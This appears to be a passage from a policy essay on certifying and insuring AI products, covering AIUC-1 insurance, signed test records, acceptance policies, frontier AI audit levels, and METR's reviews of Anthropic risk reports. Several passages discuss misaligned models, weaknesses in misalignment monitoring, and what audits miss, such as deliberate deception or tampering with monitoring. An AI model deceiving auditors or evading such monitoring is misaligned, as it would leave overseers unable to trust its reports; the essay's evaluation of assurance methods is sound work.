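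ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get a policy backed by AIUC-1. The policy covers the actions of voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers use, and the certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. ElevenLabs also contributes to the standard, as it discloses in its guide, *What is AIUC-1*. Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that Lovable became the first coding-agent platform with the certificate in August 2026, and that the certificate came with underwriting from Lloyd's, the London insurance market.

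An insurer can't easily convert 5,000 simulations into an expected loss. If they were a random sample of real calls and the agent passed them all, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.06%, or 600 failures in a million calls. But the testers are trying to make the agent fail, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower, or higher in situations they didn't think of. The insurer also needs to know the cost of a typical failure, which a pass rate doesn't include.

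Companies that sell AIUC-1 services describe the certificate differently. BSI, which sells one of the required audits, says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that it helps a company demonstrate that its agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for businesses to use. CompliancePoint, a consultancy, says only in *What is AIUC-1* that a certified company takes AI governance seriously and has implemented and tested its controls. CompliancePoint's description is closer to what an audit of controls can support.

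Zeltser is mainly concerned that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents.

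That reply is reasonable if AIUC bears a large share of the losses. It is much weaker if AIUC mainly earns fees and commission while the insurers behind it pay the claims. AIUC would also collect its fees immediately, whereas serious claims could take years to arrive. But a company that both tests agents and handles claims can learn which failures cost money and add tests for them, which Northgate cannot do. An outside insurer should ask AIUC what share of each claim it pays.

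The insurer also needs to check which product the certificate covers. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to certify. If the homework assistant's vendor certified only its customer-service agent, the certificate would be irrelevant to a policy that covers the homework assistant.

### Performance cover and exclusions

Insurers can also tie the payout to a model's measured performance. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold such cover since 2018. Its specialists assess the model's performance and agree a minimum level with the customer, and the policy pays if the model falls below that level in use. The insurer loses money if step 5 of the six-step inference fails, so it has a strong reason to test under realistic conditions. This works best for errors that are easy to count, such as a fraud detector's missed cases, and less well for rare disasters.

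Other insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Older policies often don't mention AI, and Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, warns that disputes over them may already be forming. Testudo, a start-up, sells separate cover for generative AI, so it benefits when traditional insurers worry about the risk. Its chief executive told S&P Global that they were worried about "silently covering a risk that they don't really understand".

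Not every insurer is retreating from AI cover. CFC has been adding explicit AI cover to its policies since June, most recently to its intellectual property policy (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). A buyer therefore can't infer much from the words "certified and insured". The homework assistant's vendor could have a genuine AI certificate and a genuine liability policy that excludes claims over anything the assistant says.

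### Whether controls predict losses

Cyber insurers have had much longer than AI insurers to learn which controls reduce claims. They had good reason to ask about multi-factor authentication (MFA). Farella Braun + Martel cite a study by Google and two universities in which extra login checks blocked all automated attacks on Google accounts, 99% of bulk phishing attacks and 66% of targeted attacks. But the study measured blocked attacks, and insurers need to know how much MFA reduces losses.

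Travelers (2025) reported that ransomware groups were repeatedly targeting remote-access accounts that had weak passwords and no MFA. Its data came from leak sites, where criminals name their victims. These data can't show how much safer companies with MFA were, because they don't include the companies that escaped. To measure the difference, an insurer has to compare claim rates among customers with and without MFA. The broker Marsh McLennan made this kind of comparison in 2023, using clients' questionnaire answers and claims. It found that MFA helped only when a company used it for all remote logins, administrator accounts and sensitive data. An unqualified "yes" on a form like the one ICS signed would therefore be a poor guide to losses unless someone checked how widely the company used MFA.

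Attackers also adapt. In a report on the third quarter of 2025, Travelers described a campaign in which attackers logged in to accounts that had MFA switched on. Travelers' *Q2 2026 Cyber Threat Report* (2026) links a rise in account takeovers to stolen tokens, which let an intruder skip the login. A control that predicted losses well in 2022 may predict them less well now, and an insurer that keeps giving the same discount for it will gradually undercharge.

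Also according to the 2025 report, attacks on a single remote-access technology accounted for more than half of Travelers' ransomware claims over two months. Certificates for individual customers don't reveal shared weaknesses like this, which could be worse for AI because so many products use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 homework assistants, each with a 1% chance of a serious claim in a year. If the claims are independent, it should expect about ten a year and almost never more than 25. If all the assistants use the same model and every claim comes from a flaw in it, the insurer might have no claims for decades and then 1,000 at once, even if every assistant has a valid certificate.

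Insurers have had little time to learn whether AI certificates predict losses. Policies linked to AIUC-1 have existed for at most a little over a year, and few agents have one. Suppose that 4% of uncertified vendors make a claim each year, and that the true rate for certified vendors is half that. An insurer would need to follow about 1,100 vendors of each kind for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller insurer could follow 220 of each for five years, but by then most of the vendors would probably have replaced the models that the auditors tested.

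## Writing and checking statements so that their limits are seen

An insurer can eventually compare certificates with claims, but the school authority has to choose a homework assistant from the records it has now. Northgate did not record that the prompts were short and polite, that it had tested the model without the vendor's filter, or when it ran the test. It knew all this and could have signed it along with the rate.

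### Limits that software can read

One way to record a limit is a scope label, a signed field that shows what a record covers. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) uses one in receipts for AI agents that pass work to agents run by other companies. When an agent produces an output, its host software signs the output's digest, an expiry time and the label. The label can specify a whole session, one turn of a conversation, one use of a tool or a set number of tokens. Changing the label would invalidate the signature, so nobody can pass off a receipt for one turn as a receipt for the session.

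The receipts added little time in a trial on one computer, where a job took 813 milliseconds on average with the signed evidence and 771 without it. But the prototype doesn't number the sessions or the outputs within them, so a reader can't confirm that a "session" receipt covers everything in the session. Liu and Yu acknowledge this gap. A scope label helps with step 6 of the six-step inference, because the reader can compare what the signer covered with what the decision requires, but it doesn't help with step 3, since a dishonest signer can choose a false label.

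An expiry date helps with step 4. Suppose vendors replace their models at random times, every 90 days on average. A 30-day-old record then has a 72% chance of still describing the model in use, and a 180-day-old record has a 14% chance. Comparing digests is much more reliable, so expiry dates are most useful when the school has no digest to compare. A shorter expiry period means paying for more tests.

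Revoking a key doesn't withdraw a faulty record, so Northgate could also publish a list of withdrawn records and put the list's address in each record it signs. This would help with step 3, but only after someone had found the error.

Where Northgate puts these limits also matters. Under the in-toto rules, software ignores fields it doesn't recognise, so that older programs can read newer records. If Northgate only added a field called "not tested", a school with older software would see the same green tick as before. Northgate could avoid this by giving the record a new predicate type that names the exact test. A policy that accepts only the old type would then reject the record.

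### The invented record, rewritten

| Field | Original record | Rewritten record | Step it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate type | "Toxicity test" | "Toxicity test, version 3", with a published definition of "toxic" and the scoring method | 6 |
| Subject | Digest X | Digest X | 4 |
| System tested | None | Model only, without the vendor's instructions, filter or tools | 4 |
| Prompts | Dataset digest D; 10,000 prompts | The same, plus "single short questions in English, written by adults" | 5 |
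| Result | 240 toxic replies; 2.4% | The same, plus a 95% range of 2.1% to 2.7% | 6 |
| Runs | None | 1 of 1 | 5 |
| Test dates | None | 2 to 3 November 2026 | 4 |
| Expiry | None | 30 April 2027, or earlier if the vendor changes the model | 4 |
| Withdrawals | None | Address of Northgate's list | 3 |
| Payment | None | The vendor paid for the test | 3 |

The entry for the system tested matters because few tests cover a whole system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a review in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

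Northgate could fill in the new fields in a few minutes, but it might lose business by doing so, because a vendor choosing between two testing firms may prefer the one whose records don't state their limits.

### Rules for accepting a record

The school can remove that advantage by refusing records that lack the fields it needs. It would write an acceptance policy, a set of rules that its software applies to every record:

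- The signer is on the school's list for this kind of test.
- The predicate type is version 3 of the toxicity test.
- The digest matches the model that the vendor will supply.
- The test ended within the past 90 days.
- The top of the 95% range is below 3%.
- The prompts include long conversations in children's language.
- The record is not on the signer's list of withdrawn records.
- If a field is missing, or the software can't reach the list, it rejects the record.

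The rewritten record fails this policy because its prompts were short questions written by adults. The school would also have rejected the original record, but because fields were missing, so it would not have learned that the test was unsuitable. The policy could also require evidence that the vendor committed to its model before Northgate drew the prompts.

Such a policy can settle steps 2 and 4 and enforce the parts of steps 5 and 6 that the school can write as rules. It can't detect a signer who falsely enters "long conversations". Someone also has to update the list of signers and deal with good products that fail on a technicality, which may tempt people to switch checks off. Some picture-checking tools accepted Nikon's fake photograph because their check for revoked certificates was off by default.

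SLSA gives examples of such policies for ordinary software. A package registry can reject an upload that didn't come from the project's official source code, and a user's own software can refuse a package from an unapproved build platform. These rules work well against impostors, but not against an attack like the one on TanStack.

### One signed verdict on many records

A real product might come with dozens of signed records, covering its model, its training data and every software component. Few schools could decide which signers and tests to accept for all of them. SLSA provides for a verification summary, in which one verifier evaluates the records and signs a verdict. The summary identifies the product, the verifier, the policy it applied, the levels it confirmed and the result, either "passed" or "failed".

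Suppose 300 schools are considering an AI assistant that comes with 40 records. Without a summary, the schools would make 12,000 checks in total. With a summary, a national purchasing body would check the 40 records and each school would check only the summary. Computers can do 12,000 checks quickly, so the larger saving is in human work. One team of experts decides which testing firms are competent, so 300 schools don't each have to. The vendor can also show that it passed without revealing its suppliers or build process.

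The summary hides detail. If the limit is 3%, assistants with toxicity rates of 0.4% and 2.9% both get "passed". Listing the records that the verifier examined is optional, so the school may not be able to look further. The summary gives the date of the appraisal, so a two-year-old test can appear under a verdict dated yesterday. A mistake by the purchasing body also affects all 300 schools.

A summary in SLSA's format can count a package's dependencies by level. An empty count means that the package has no dependencies, while a missing count means that the verifier makes no claim about them. A summary about an AI system should likewise distinguish "tested and found no problems" from "not tested".

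A school that relies on a summary trusts one verifier instead of many signers. This is worthwhile if the verifier is more competent than the school and doesn't depend on the vendor for its income. The school should still read the policy once, since "passed" has no meaning without it.

### Levels of confidence in an AI audit

"Passed" also doesn't show how thoroughly the verifier checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that develop the most capable models. A higher level means more access, more time and more confidence in the auditor's conclusion.

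| Level | Time and access | Problems it can detect | Problems it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model through an API, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the company's documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months; some access to the model's internals, samples of logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Negligence; favourable test results picked from a larger set | Sophisticated fraud; problems in areas the auditor didn't sample | $1 million or more |
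| 3, high | Several years; full access to every model and authority to examine any process | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring system itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

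The levels mainly concern steps 3 and 4. A Level 1 auditor largely takes the company's word about anything the auditor can't test. A Level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that the audited model is the one in use. Levels 3 and 4 are for readers who think the company might lie. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered Level 1 achievable and recommended Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They did not think Levels 3 and 4 were feasible yet.

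They also want certificates to lapse automatically. Each certificate would specify the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it depends on, and the auditor would flag or downgrade it if any of these changed materially. There is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as material, which is a serious gap for products that change every few weeks.

Readers could easily misunderstand the level numbers. A level describes confidence in a conclusion, and the conclusion may be unfavorable. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. That company could then truthfully advertise a "Level 3 audit". The lowest level is also called "limited assurance", a label that investors in the experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues discounted only half as much as auditors did. A level should therefore always appear next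 to the finding it describes.

Brundage and colleagues say that their cost estimates are very uncertain. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would benefit from demand for audits because they evaluate or insure AI systems. Even so, the columns on what each level can miss are unusually frank for a paper with such contributors. A small vendor of homework software could not afford any of these audits, but it could also list what a test would have missed.

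### An opinion with its grounds and limits

METR, a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents, published an opinion of this kind on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) in October 2026. The report had concluded in August that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring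 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers were equally open about how they had worked. They called the review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions after receiving its comments.

Suppose Anthropic had turned this into a badge that read "Independently reviewed: misalignment risk low". The badge would be accurate, but many readers would take it as praise for Anthropic's safeguards, which the reviewers specifically declined to give. These readers would also draw the wrong conclusion about the next model. If the risk is low because models aren't very capable, the finding weakens as soon as a more capable one appears. The badge omits this reason to ask for a new assessment, which readers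 would find in the full review.

A short summary can keep some of the doubt about a conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, used the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", which gives the conclusion and a warning about the evidence, but not the reason for the conclusion. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's 186-page report rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Someone who saw only "low" would not know that the rating had got worse.

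Another review shows why a reviewer's reasons matter as much as its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development was very low. But METR found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed without later evidence, including its own tests. A badge reading "METR agrees" would have wrongly suggested that METR accepted the report's argument.

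A short document can state its limits. In June, METR (2026) reported on the model Claude Mythos 5 in under 300 words. It listed its sources of information, including 38 difficult software tasks, and said that these had not established an upper limit on the model's abilities. It concluded that the model was "likely unable" to automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, and added that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

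Confidentiality is a harder problem than length. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR much deeper access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The deeper access gave METR a better basis for its opinion, but the public could check less of the reasoning. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least lets readers see where they are relying on its judgement.

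### Four layers of detail

Most parents won't read even 300 words, so a record also needs a short version that links to longer ones. C2PA recommends four layers for showing the history of a picture. The last column of the table applies the idea to the homework assistant.

| Layer | What the viewer of a picture sees | What a parent or school could see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An icon or short text showing that a record exists and whether it is valid | "2.4% toxic replies to short questions. Long chats not tested." |
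| 2 | The signer, the time and how the picture originated | Northgate's name, the test dates, the range and the expiry date |
| 3 | The full history of edits and source material | The rewritten record and the definition of "toxic" |
| 4 | All the technical data, for investigators | The signature, digests, scoring script and logs |

Layers mainly help with step 6, because each reader can find the limits that affect their own decision. They require some design work and screen space. The first layer deserves the most care, since many people will see nothing else. C2PA recommends its icon by default, but an icon would repeat the problem of the green tick. In the experiment by Trattner and colleagues, readers found a picture's origin much less clear from the logo alone than from the detailed labels. C2PA also accepts text, which leaves room for the result and its main limit.

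The guidance also calls for labels such as "Recorded by the capture device" and "Entered by the creator" in the second and third layers, to distinguish facts that the signing device recorded from facts that somebody typed in. A school's screen could similarly separate "Measured by Northgate" from "Supplied by the vendor". This would help with step 3, because a reader could see which statements Northgate had reason to know were true.

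### Audit cards

The middle layers need standard contents, or each auditor will choose the most flattering ones. In 2025 Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed the audit card, a form for reporting the context of an AI evaluation. Its six headings cover who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. The researchers found that most existing evaluation reports left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the kind of access the evaluators had.

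A card would help with steps 3 and 6 and would take an auditor little extra time, since the auditor already knows the answers. An empty box is also easier to notice than a missing paragraph. But the auditor fills in the card, so it has the same weakness as a scope label.

Some evidence suggests that standard forms are practical. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a full assurance process with a report template borrowed from accounting. They tried it on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They found early signs that the process was usable and could identify problems specific to each system. This evidence comes from people who produce and evaluate such reports, so it doesn't show whether a buyer who reads one makes a better decision.

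### Whether anyone will read the limits

All these remedies depend on someone paying attention to the limits. The history of audits suggests that most readers will skip the qualifications and remember only the certification. Buyers file SOC 2 reports without reading them, and rewording audit reports has had mixed results. Vendors also have a strong incentive to advertise "2.4%" and omit "short questions only".

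Most people arguably don't need to read the signed record if somebody competent reads it for them. Microsoft did this with WebTrust reports on certification authorities, so people using its software never had to know the reports existed. A school platform could apply an acceptance policy to every assistant and offer only those that pass. Parents would then benefit from the record's expiry date and scope label without seeing either.

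This works for limits that can be recorded in a data field. Software can reject an expired record or a test on the wrong kind of prompt, but it can't determine whether METR was right to rest its conclusion on the models' limited capabilities. Experts have to make judgments like that on the public's behalf, and the public then has to trust them.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying too heavily on signed statements. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. If evaluators give opinions without showing the evidence, other researchers can't develop standards for judging it. Her objection is strong for opinions like METR's, because experts may reasonably disagree about what the evidence means. It is much weaker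 for Northgate's test, which has a fixed dataset and scoring method. Where companies insist on secrecy, a list of the missing evidence, like METR's, is a reasonable minimum.

An intermediary's approval can also become another badge. If the school platform put "Approved" beside each assistant, parents might again conclude that the assistant was good at maths. The platform could instead show no mark and leave out the assistants that fail. Chrome took a similar approach when it dropped the padlock but kept its warnings about unencrypted sites.
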